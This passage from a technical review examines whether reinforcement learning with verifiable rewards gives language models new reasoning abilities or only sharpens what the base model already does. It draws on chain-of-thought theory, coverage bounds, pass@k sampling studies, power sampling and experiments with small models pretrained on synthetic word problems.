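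The positive results in the table assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network normalises its inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. On this theory, a few extra tokens add little, and the trace has to get longer as the problem gets larger.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, construct a transformer that evaluates a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates by writing the output of one gate as each token. Such circuits can perform any computation on inputs of a given length. To produce the next token, attention fetches the values of that gate's inputs from earlier in the text, and the rest of the layer combines them. A trace of T tokens can thus evaluate any circuit with T gates, however deep. The construction stores the circuit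 in the network's position encodings and needs a different network for each input length. It proves that suitable parameters exist but does not show that training would find them.

Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is a popular example of what a chain of thought adds, but the result depends on numerical precision. Li and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed depth whose numbers have a fixed number of bits cannot compute parity on long inputs without intermediate steps. It can if the precision is allowed to grow with the logarithm of the input length. The cups are a safer example because the limit still holds with the extra precision, though it depends on the unproved conjecture about circuits.

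Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on the composition of such rearrangements. Networks that wrote down the running result learned the task. To test whether the written steps helped only by providing more labels to learn from, they trained other networks with the same running results as targets, one at each position of the input, but did not let these networks read the results back. These networks failed, with accuracy mostly around 20 per cent, which is chance when there are five positions to choose from. On addition modulo 7, a problem that parallel computation handles well, shallow networks with the same extra labels did fine at moderate lengths. For the rearrangements, then, the labels were not enough, and the network had to feed its results back in.

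These results do not depend on reinforcement learning. The theorems apply equally to a base model that imitates a worked example in its prompt, and the networks in the experiment learned from ordinary supervised data. Part of a reasoning model's lead over an older chat model may therefore come from computation that the older model could also have done by writing more. This partly favours the same-shaping account, but the tokens have to carry intermediate results, and whether a model writes useful steps depends on its training. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as a solution and did no better than when it answered directly.

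### Why labelled steps make learning easier

A network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds. In a harder version of parity, for example, only some of the positions in a 20-bit string count, and the learner has to discover which. There are about a million possible subsets. Any wrong subset, even one that is off by a single position, gives the right answer on exactly half of all strings. If the learner sees only strings and answers, a nearly correct guess therefore scores no better than chance, and gradient training, which follows small improvements, has almost nothing to guide it. A few dozen examples and some linear algebra would identify the subset, but for a learner that improves gradually, the time required can grow exponentially with the number of bits.

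Now suppose each example also shows the running result after every bit. If the result flips when there is a 1 at position 7, then position 7 counts. Whether each of the 20 positions counts becomes a separate yes-or-no question that takes only a few examples to settle. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) cites several similar proofs. In one from 2022, Wies and colleagues showed that step-level examples can reduce the learning time for some problems from exponential to polynomial.

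This supports the claim that training on traces differs from training on answers, but it favours SFT on worked solutions, where every step is a label. RLVR also trains on traces, but without labels for which steps were right.

### How much an outcome reward reveals

Measured in data, the loss may be surprisingly small. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner with a fixed collection of traces, each with a single total score. The learner fits a score for every step, so that the step scores in each trace add up to its total, and then trains on the fitted scores as though someone had supplied them. For traces of H steps, the resulting error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of the order of

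H^(3/2) × √( C log(M/δ) / N )

where N is the number of traces, M the number of scoring rules under consideration (one of which must be correct) and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage at the level of steps. It is the largest factor by which the policy is more likely than the model that wrote the data to reach some state and take some action there. With C held fixed, the error grows polynomially with the length of the trace, where one might have expected exponential growth.

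A fitted rule could score one step too high and a later one too low and still match every total, just as the errors cancelled in the trace that computed 17 × 24 from 350 and 58. Jia and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that many routes can pass through the same intermediate state. If the errors before that state varied from route to route, the same continuation could not cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong. The errors in a rule that matches the totals must therefore be close to constant on each side of the state, so they also cancel for a new policy that combines the routes differently.

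This result is less reassuring for text if the state is everything written so far, because only one route then leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their discussion of DPO, that step-level coverage in this case essentially reduces to coverage of whole traces, which can be exponentially worse. Their result helps with reasoning to the extent that different texts reach equivalent positions, such as two derivations that both arrive at x = 4, and the network treats them alike. The result also covers only the amount of data needed, not computing time, and a lack of data was not the obstacle in the parity problem.

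Jia and colleagues also consider learners that can restart the model from a partial trace and measure how often it succeeds. In the multiplication example, the chance of success was 0.45 before the product 17 × 4, and it became 0.8 after 68 and 0.1 after 58. The change (+0.35 or −0.35) is the advantage of the step. They prove that a policy which maximises total advantage also maximises success, whichever model continued the traces. Using the chance of success itself (0.8 or 0.1) as the reward lacks this guarantee, because adding it up over the steps counts the same expected success repeatedly. In their counterexample, the policy that maximises this sum falls short of the best achievable reward by at least a third of a point. An answer checker can therefore in principle supply step-level rewards without human labels, though estimating them takes many extra samples.

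### What the base model must already cover

Successful traces still have to turn up. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on what any algorithm can do when they are rare. Their learner can draw responses from the model and can ask for the reward of a response, and they count the two separately. The limit depends on the coverage coefficient

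C = max π*(y) / π₀(y)

taken over all prompts and responses, where π₀ is the starting model and π* the optimum under the KL penalty. If the optimum puts nearly all its probability on a solution that the starting model writes once in a million attempts, C is about a million.

The number of rewards the learner needs does not have to grow with C, because an algorithm can choose the most informative responses to check. But in the worst case, the number of responses it has to draw is at least of the order of C, unless the KL penalty already keeps the optimum closer to the starting model than that. The proof uses a case with one good response hidden among a great many. The learner can either try different parameters until some setting favours that response, which takes exponentially many tries, or sample from the starting model until the response appears.

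The theorem suggests that trouble with very rare successes is not unique to GRPO, and it gives theoretical support to Yue and colleagues' view that the base model sets the limit. But Foster and colleagues' setting rules out the most plausible way past that limit. The proof uses a single prompt, so there are no easier problems to learn from. The model's features are also fixed, and training changes only how it weighs them, much like retraining only the last layer of a network.

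Foster and colleagues show that the requirement can be much weaker if the optimal policy also writes its response one token at a time, within the same simple class of models, and the algorithm may restart from partial responses. The base model then only needs to cover good responses token by token. For example, take a solution of 50 steps and treat each step as one token. If the base model takes the right step with probability 0.8 each time and the optimal policy always does, the coefficient is 1/0.8⁵⁰, or about 70,000, for the whole solution, but only 1.25 for a single step. "The base model must already cover good solutions" can thus mean that it sometimes writes the whole solution, or only that it has a fair chance of getting each next step right, which is far easier to satisfy.

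### Which steps an outcome reward reinforces

Even good coverage does not guarantee success. Barzilai and colleagues study a model that has a fixed set of operations from pretraining and chooses one of them at each step. Training changes only the choice, so this is about as pure a version of the same-shaping account as one could write down. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

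ρ = (chance of success if the model picks the operation) / (chance of success if it picks another)

In the multiplication example, the ratio for writing 68 is 0.8/0.1 = 8. They prove that the average update makes an operation more likely when its ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. If the right operation at every step keeps a ratio of at least 1 + α throughout training, and every wrong operation's ratio stays below 1, the model learns the whole sequence. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps and in proportion to 1 + 1/α.

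Parity, which was easy with labelled steps, fails this condition badly. Suppose the model scans 20 bits and at first decides at random whether each one counts. Half of its traces get the right answer, so it is rewarded often. But a correct decision about one bit raises the chance of success only if the other 19 decisions are also correct, which has probability 1/2¹⁹. That makes α about two in a million.

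Barzilai and colleagues expect ordinary reasoning problems to be easier, since a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer whatever the other steps are. In their model of this, each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by some factor λ below 1. With λ = 0.5 at every step, α is at least 1 however long the problem is. This result for RLVR counts only updates on successful traces, though, and their algorithm keeps sampling until it has one. If a 50-step problem has λ = 0.5 and the model picks the right operation half the time, a trace succeeds with probability 0.75⁵⁰, or about once in 1.8 million attempts, so the sampling problem that Foster and colleagues describe remains. Starting with shorter problems might avoid it, if the developer has them.

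The last example from Barzilai and colleagues shows how much final accuracy can depend on the starting model. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2, with the same probabilities for both prompts. The checker accepts "1, 1" for either prompt and "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Let p₀ be the starting probability of writing 1 at each position. A trace that begins with 1 succeeds with probability p₀, and a trace that begins with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)/2. The first probability is larger only if p₀ is above 1/3. They prove that, with very large batches, training ends at 100 per cent accuracy if p₀ is above 1/3 and at 50 per cent if it is below.

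With p₀ at 0.3, the starting model writes "1, 1" in 9 per cent of its attempts, so 50 attempts give it at least a 99 per cent chance of solving either prompt. After training, it always writes "2, 2" and never solves the second prompt, because a worse pattern earned more reward at the start.

### The multiplicative barrier

The five-step example of Wang and colleagues illustrates what they call the multiplicative barrier, which rises steeply with the number of steps. For 50 independent steps, each with accuracy q, the formula q⁵⁰ gives:

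| Accuracy per step | Success in one attempt | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | nearly 100% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 0.80 to 0.95 makes a model about 5,400 times as likely to solve a 50-step problem, so a practically unsolvable problem becomes solvable. Training maximises the average reward over all problems, however, so it may weaken some skills, which Wang and colleagues call capability erosion. If a skill falls from 0.95 to 0.80, a 50-step problem that relies on it at every step becomes practically unsolvable.

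Wang and colleagues count the improvement as a new ability, because a model that needs about 70,000 attempts per success cannot usefully solve the problem. The trained model's success rate of 0.077 is above the range they treat as unsolvable but below the 0.125 they require for reliable solving, which would take a step accuracy of about 0.96. Even the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allow would give the untrained model only a 1.5 per cent chance of success. A defender of the same-shaping account therefore cannot dismiss the case by pointing to repeated sampling.

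Such a defender can say that the model already took the right step four times out of five, and that raising this probability from 0.80 to 0.95 is sharpening, repeated over 50 steps. Moreover, if the right step really has probability 0.8 at every stage, a base model that always took its most probable step, instead of sampling, would solve the problem every time without any training.

That reply works only if 0.8 is the model's chance of getting each step right. It could instead be an average over steps the model nearly always gets right and steps it nearly always gets wrong. In that case, neither taking the most likely step nor sampling more would help much, and training would have to supply something the model mostly lacked. Both situations can produce the same average accuracy per step, but the first is much better evidence for sharpening.

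The calculation also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. A model that has chosen a good approach will tend to get many of the later steps right. Suppose accuracy is 0.95 per step in half of the attempts and 0.65 in the other half. The average is still 0.80, but the chance of solving the problem is about 0.038, roughly 2,700 times what the simple formula gives. When errors cluster like this, the barrier is much lower, and the base model is much more likely to succeed with repeated sampling.

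It also assumes that no error is ever corrected. If the model makes a mistake in 20 per cent of its steps but corrects three quarters of them, its effective accuracy per step is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. That is the same gain as in the table, although the model is no more accurate on its first try at each step. The gain comes from checking, the skill that Setlur and Kumar expect training to chain with the others, and checking makes the trace longer.

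## Repeated-sampling tests of what trained models can solve

Researchers can't determine from theory how often a real base model solves a hard problem, but they can measure it by letting the model try many times. Yue and colleagues did this for a wide range of models and found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions once both get enough attempts. Later studies have often found the same pattern. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that RLVR teaches a model nothing new, because the total number of solved problems can fall while some problems become solvable for the first time, and a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has little ability to solve it.

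### The crossing curves

Most of the comparisons are in mathematics. Yue and colleagues took LLaMA-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and compared each with a version that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They added two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The sampling temperature was 0.6 (a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely). Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest.

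With one attempt per problem, the trained models beat the base models on every benchmark. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the strongest trained models led their base models by nearly 30 per cent with one attempt, but they also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew.

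To see how this can happen, suppose a benchmark has ten problems and the base model solves each of them in 2 per cent of its attempts. After training, the model solves seven of them 60 per cent of the time and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 42 per cent and the base model 2. With 128 attempts, the trained model reaches its maximum of 70 per cent, while the base model reaches about 92. These scores would be almost the same if the trained model still solved the last three problems once in 10,000 attempts, so a loss of coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the model can no longer produce the solutions.

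The curves also crossed in programming and in problems that include pictures. But the programming models started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, so those results show what RLVR does to a model that has already been fine-tuned.

The crossing is less uniform in the runs that Yue and colleagues trained themselves. They applied six reinforcement-learning algorithms to Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems. On 821 similar test problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1 per cent and the trained models' ranged from 67.0 to 69.7. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models were slightly above the base model. The clear decline came with longer training:

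| GRPO training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain on new problems, with almost no loss of coverage. After that, the model mainly got better at the problems it was training on. Yue and colleagues tried to recover the lost coverage by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but its coverage was still lower than the base model's. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although one might expect the penalty to protect coverage.

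Distillation did raise the whole curve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT on R1's traces, stayed well above that base model at every k tested, so the test can detect an expansion of coverage. The result is less useful for comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, because the distilled model also had a stronger teacher and far longer traces to learn from. It also doesn't show that RLVR can't produce new patterns, because R1's own training included RLVR. Still, the study's clearest gain in coverage came from SFT, the oldest kind of fine-tuning. This fits the earlier algebra, in which the SFT gradient does not shrink when the student would almost never have written the trace.

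### The same problems, by the same traces?

A pass@k curve shows how many problems a model solves but not which ones, so Yue and colleagues listed the solved problems for the base and trained versions of the 7B model on AIME 2024. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about fifty programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve. This is good evidence that RLVR made few new problems solvable in these sets. It is weaker evidence that the trained model lost the ability to solve others, because the models differ by only four AIME problems, and a problem that the base model solved once in 1,024 attempts could easily go unsolved in a second run.

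Two models can also solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's traces were for the base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probability. On two randomly chosen AIME problems, with 16 traces from each model, the trained model's traces had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own lower-perplexity traces. They concluded that the base model was likely to write such traces itself.

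Two problems is a very small sample, and an average over tokens is a poor way to test for a rare decision. Suppose a 1,000-token trace contains one token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the model predicts the rest easily. That one token makes the trace 10,000 times less likely but raises the perplexity by less than 1 per cent.

A few tokens can account for much of the improvement from training, so average perplexity can miss the part of a trace that matters. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, generated solutions to 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, against 19.3 for the trained model. Many of the substituted tokens may have been the base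 model's second most likely, so the result doesn't show that the base model couldn't produce these traces itself.

### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of solving any given problem within 1,024 attempts. A language model can do better by narrowing the range. If the base model's successes after many attempts are mostly guesses, its lead at large k is weak evidence of better reasoning.

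To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind the rarest successes, on problems that a model solved in under 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, and it produced at least one sound trace for 24 of them. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. Of the six rarely solved problems that they could judge for each model, the base model had a sound trace for five and the trained model for four. Programming is another check because guesses almost never pass a full set of tests, and the curves crossed there too.

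It isn't always clear what counts as sound reasoning. One base-model trace that Yue and colleagues print as correct solves a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The trace uses a valid counting formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the trace still reaches the correct answer, 73.

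In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a measure called CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B, and used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each trace several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

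This answers Yue and colleagues only on the benchmarks where guessing is easiest. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model soon produced sound solutions too, and on Minerva the trained model did not improve. The grading is also a weakness, because it requires a trace to be complete as well as accurate, and a judge trained on long, explicit traces may mark down a terse solution that a mathematician would accept. But Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, and the gap remained whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them.

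Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound traces reach the correct answer more often than unsound ones. Suppose 30 per cent of traces are sound, and that sound traces succeed 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent. The average advantage is then about +1.00 for a sound trace and −0.43 for an unsound one. This explains why soundness should rise, but a defender of the same-shaping account would also expect that, since the model already produced sound traces that training could reinforce. In their own training run, CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps. Such a quick gain looks more like the model using a skill it already had than slowly building a new one.

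### Longer training on less familiar tasks

Another reply is that the trained models had little opportunity to learn anything new. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96 per cent of the MATH500 problems within 256 attempts, so training on similar problems gives it very few that it cannot already solve. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, makes this argument and claims in its title that prolonged training "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggests that earlier experiments stayed within a single domain such as mathematics and stopped before real exploration could begin. They say it also reports new reasoning patterns after training, but also some loss of coverage as measured by pass@k.

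Longer training alone can't be the remedy, since tripling the number of steps reduced coverage in the table above. If prolonged training does expand what a model can solve, much of the expansion must come from the variety of tasks or some other part of the recipe. There are some hints that the domain matters. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, which kept its lead over its starting model on recent programming problems at large k, and a study of puzzles in which the most complex ones departed from the usual pattern. Yue and colleagues themselves leave open whether larger-scale RLVR could surpass the base model. The fairest test would use tasks that the base model never solves, which are easier to construct when researchers know what the pretraining data contained.

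### Updates on problems already solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a different explanation of the falling curves. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a training problem and one succeeds. Its success rate is then roughly 1/8, so its pass@256 is roughly 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is only about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. Further training can make the model more reliable on this problem, but it cannot noticeably raise pass@256 there. It can still concentrate probability on the few solutions the model already prefers. Since most updates go to problems with at least one success, most of the training cannot noticeably increase coverage on the problem being trained, but it can reduce coverage on other problems.

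One success in eight attempts could be luck. A model with a success rate of 0.002 on a problem has about a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues allow for this by treating every success rate as equally likely before the attempts are made. A small rise in the success rate then raises pass@256, on average, by 8.73 times that amount if the model had no success in eight attempts, 0.27 times if it had one, and less than a hundredth if it had more.

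In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

That net decline includes both gains and losses. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of 976 test problems. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of these at least once. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them, and it failed every attempt at 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved.

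A problem can look newly solved by chance, even if training did not change the model's success rate on it. If that rate is 1/256, the base model fails all 256 attempts 37 per cent of the time, and the trained model then solves the problem at least once in the next evaluation 63 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues calculate how often chance alone would put every success after training and none before. The probability is a half for a problem with one success and 3 per cent for a problem with five. Of the 70 newly solved problems at epoch 2, 43 had one success and only three had five or more.

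At epoch 20 there were again three gains with at least five successes, against 32 losses of problems that the base model had solved at least five times. Luck alone would produce about equal numbers of gains and losses, so the losses are real. The gains are much less certain, partly because a few results at the 3 per cent level would be expected by chance among hundreds of problems. Chen and colleagues also point to 68 problems that stayed solved over two evaluations in a row. But every evaluation uses the same 256 base-model attempts for comparison, so one unlucky set of attempts can make a problem look newly solved each time. Sampling the base model again on the 265 problems would help to settle whether the gains are real.

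Their intervention is stronger evidence. They retrained the model with updates only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and did the same for problems with one, four or eight successes. This also tests whether training on one problem may help with others, which is not included in the arithmetic. Updates on the problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updates on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and by more as the number of successes rose.

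Because the same attempts included no correct trace, neither success-filtered SFT nor standard GRPO could have learned from them. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong trace a reward of −1, without comparing it with the rest of its group. This update makes the sampled mistakes less likely and shifts probability to everything else the model might write, including correct solutions it has not yet sampled.

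This is a real but narrow difference between reinforcement learning and training on successes alone. The model never saw a correct solution to these problems during the update, so the gain probably comes from spreading its attempts more widely. The base model could also solve many of these problems given enough attempts. Even when a problem has a pass@256 of 90 per cent, eight attempts will all fail 93 per cent of the time. A developer who drew more samples could find correct traces for many of the problems and use ordinary SFT.

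Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and ignores those with at least four in eight. It also reduces the reward for correct traces. The table compares it with REINFORCE:

| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1, base model | 64.5 | 28.5 | 24.4 | 7.4 |
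| pass@1, Boundary Gating | 75.6 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 9.9 |
| pass@256, base model | 96.2 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
| pass@256, REINFORCE | 92.0 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| pass@256, Boundary Gating | 96.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

So RLVR can improve accuracy without reducing coverage. But on the three larger benchmarks, coverage only returns to the base model's level, as expected if the base model sets the limit. The gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, from a single training run.

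### Resampling an untrained model

If RLVR only sharpens a base model, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the base model's probability for each whole text to a power (4 worked best) and sampling from the resulting distribution. This makes texts that were already likely much more likely, and it requires no answer key.

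Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it adjusts one token at a time and, unlike power sampling, doesn't account for what can follow each token. Suppose a solution can begin with A, which has one continuation with a total probability of 0.4, or with B, which has three continuations with a total probability of 0.2 each. Power sampling that squares the probabilities of the complete texts gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A is more likely. A lower temperature that squares the probabilities of the first token, 0.4 and 0.6, gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so B is more likely.

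Nobody can compute these weights for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides between the old and new versions mainly by how likely each is under the base model. It does this ten times before going on to the next block. The results, in per cent correct on a single final answer, were:

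| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86 per cent of GRPO's gain for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone, which requires no extra compute, recovered 67 per cent for one and 54 per cent for the other. The programming results are weaker evidence, since the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, and for Phi the training seems to have gone badly wrong. With many attempts, power sampling matched the base model's coverage on MATH500, while GRPO fell behind.

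The method generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for traces of 679 tokens. Karan and Du compare this with the compute used for one epoch of GRPO, but a developer trains the model once and would have to resample for every question. The multiplier also grows with trace length, and at the same settings it would be about 130 for traces of 10,000 tokens. Later variants aim to use less compute. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain of the next token, and *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidate texts together and resamples among them.

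The method has done much worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran it with the same power and number of rewrites on three newer pairs of models. On MATH-500, it beat sampling at temperature 0.6 by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, or 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it did no better overall than always taking the most likely token, and more of the long traces ended in repetition or without an answer. The two studies' results differ less than these percentages suggest, because Karan and Du measured their gains against ordinary sampling. Their improvement over low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 was only 3 to 8 points.

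For short solutions to familiar problems, then, much of what RLVR adds was already available from the base model. The failure on AIME doesn't refute the same-shaping account, because power sampling favours likely texts, while RLVR favours correct ones. On hard problems, the base model's most likely solution is often wrong, and a checker can then supply information about correctness that sharpening by likelihood can't.

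### Attempts, prompts and reliable success

Which model looks more capable can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In tests of Qwen3-4B on AIME, Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model led the original by 8 to 10 percentage points up to 64 attempts and by under 5 points at 128. At 256 attempts the two were level, each solving about 61 per cent of the problems. Even if all 256 attempts at a problem fail, the model's true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

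Even unlimited attempts would not reveal every solution a model gives some probability to, because Yue and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all sampled with a top-p of 0.95. At each step, this setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. If one token has 97 per cent, no other token can appear at that step, however large k is. A solution that needs one of the excluded tokens is counted as impossible, for both the base model and the trained model.

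The prompt and the rules for reading answers also affect scores, mostly at small k. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 was 34.5 per cent in Yue and colleagues' tests, and 49.8 or 62.8 per cent in Karan and Du's, depending on the temperature. After GRPO it was about 74 per cent in both, so the apparent gain from training ranges from 11 to 40 points. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer from any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues raised a base model's accuracy on AIME from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent just by making it begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does. If a model can solve a problem but often gets the format wrong, its score falls sharply at pass@1 and hardly at all at pass@256. Formatting errors therefore probably explain some of the base models' catching up.

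The trained model's coverage can also understate what training taught it. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the trained model's choices into the base model's text, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. The combination's lead over the base model, about 6 points, was within the margin of error. They point out that the combination is a third model, so its successes do not prove that RLVR created solutions the base model lacked. But the trained model's choices were more useful than its narrow range of outputs had suggested.

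A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if somebody can recognise the right attempt. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may be useful if a test suite or proof checker can identify the success, but otherwise the user has to choose among 1,000 answers. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, the base model's 16 attempts included the right answer for 30 per cent of the AIME problems, but the right answer was the most common one for only 17 per cent.

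## Experiments on artificial tasks with known training data

Outsiders don't know exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, which limits what repeated sampling can establish. When Qwen2.5 solves a competition problem once in a thousand attempts, it may have worked out the solution, or it may have seen a near copy of the problem on a website during pretraining. When it solves the same problem reliably after RLVR, the training may have added a skill or only made the solution from the website easier to recall. Some researchers have therefore built artificial tasks, in which they either pretrain a small model from scratch on text they generated or teach an existing model operations under made-up names. Either way, they know much more about which component skills the model had and which combinations it had practised.

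These experiments are the best evidence so far that RLVR can train a model to solve problems that the starting model could not solve in practice. They also show how much must be in place before RLVR begins, though their results on this partly conflict.

### A model pretrained only on word problems

The most thorough of these studies controls every stage of training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used a program that generates a graph of quantities that depend on one another and turns it into a word problem. (This is Xiang Yue, not Yang Yue, who led the repeated-sampling study.) A simple problem would be: "Brightford has 3 elementary schools and 2 high schools. Evervale has twice as many schools as Brightford. How many schools does Evervale have?" Solving it takes two operations, an addition and a doubling.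 The program can also write the same problem about zoo animals or make the chain of operations longer.

They pretrained models with 100 million parameters only on such problems and their worked solutions, using 10 billion tokens of data and a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens. The stories were about zoos, schools and film festivals. Each problem had 2 to 10 operations, and problems with 8 to 10 made up half of the data. After pretraining, with 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved nearly all of those with up to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20.

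The next stage was GRPO on about 200,000 problems, in four separate runs that differed only in difficulty: 7–10 operations (8–10 in the paper's data table), 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20. The evaluation counted an attempt as correct only if every intermediate quantity and the final answer were right, which a program could check against the original graph. Lucky answers, a persistent worry with AIME problems, therefore can't explain the results.

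On familiar problems, with 2–10 operations, all four runs improved pass@1 and none improved pass@128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, but here the model's pretraining data is fully known. On longer problems, the result depended on the length of the training problems. Training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15–20 operations, which were longer than any in either stage of training. The largest gain in coverage was 42 per cent. When the training problems had 7–10 or 17–20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising.

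Zhang, Neubig and Yue use "edge of competence" to mean the range of problem difficulty in which training is productive. They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but solves at least once in many attempts, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. They also recommend choosing new problems as the model improves.

Pretraining had covered every operation and chains of up to ten of them, so a defender of the same-shaping account can argue that training may have raised the accuracy of each step only a little, and that these small gains compounded over long chains. But compounding alone fits the starting model poorly. If each operation succeeded with probability 0.7, independently of the others, pass@128 would be 97 per cent at 10 operations and still 19 per cent at 18. The actual model solved nearly all problems at 10 operations and almost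 none at 18. Its accuracy per step probably fell on problems longer than those it had seen. If so, much of what GRPO added was the ability to stay accurate at unfamiliar lengths, which is a modest new skill, though it did let the model solve more problems.

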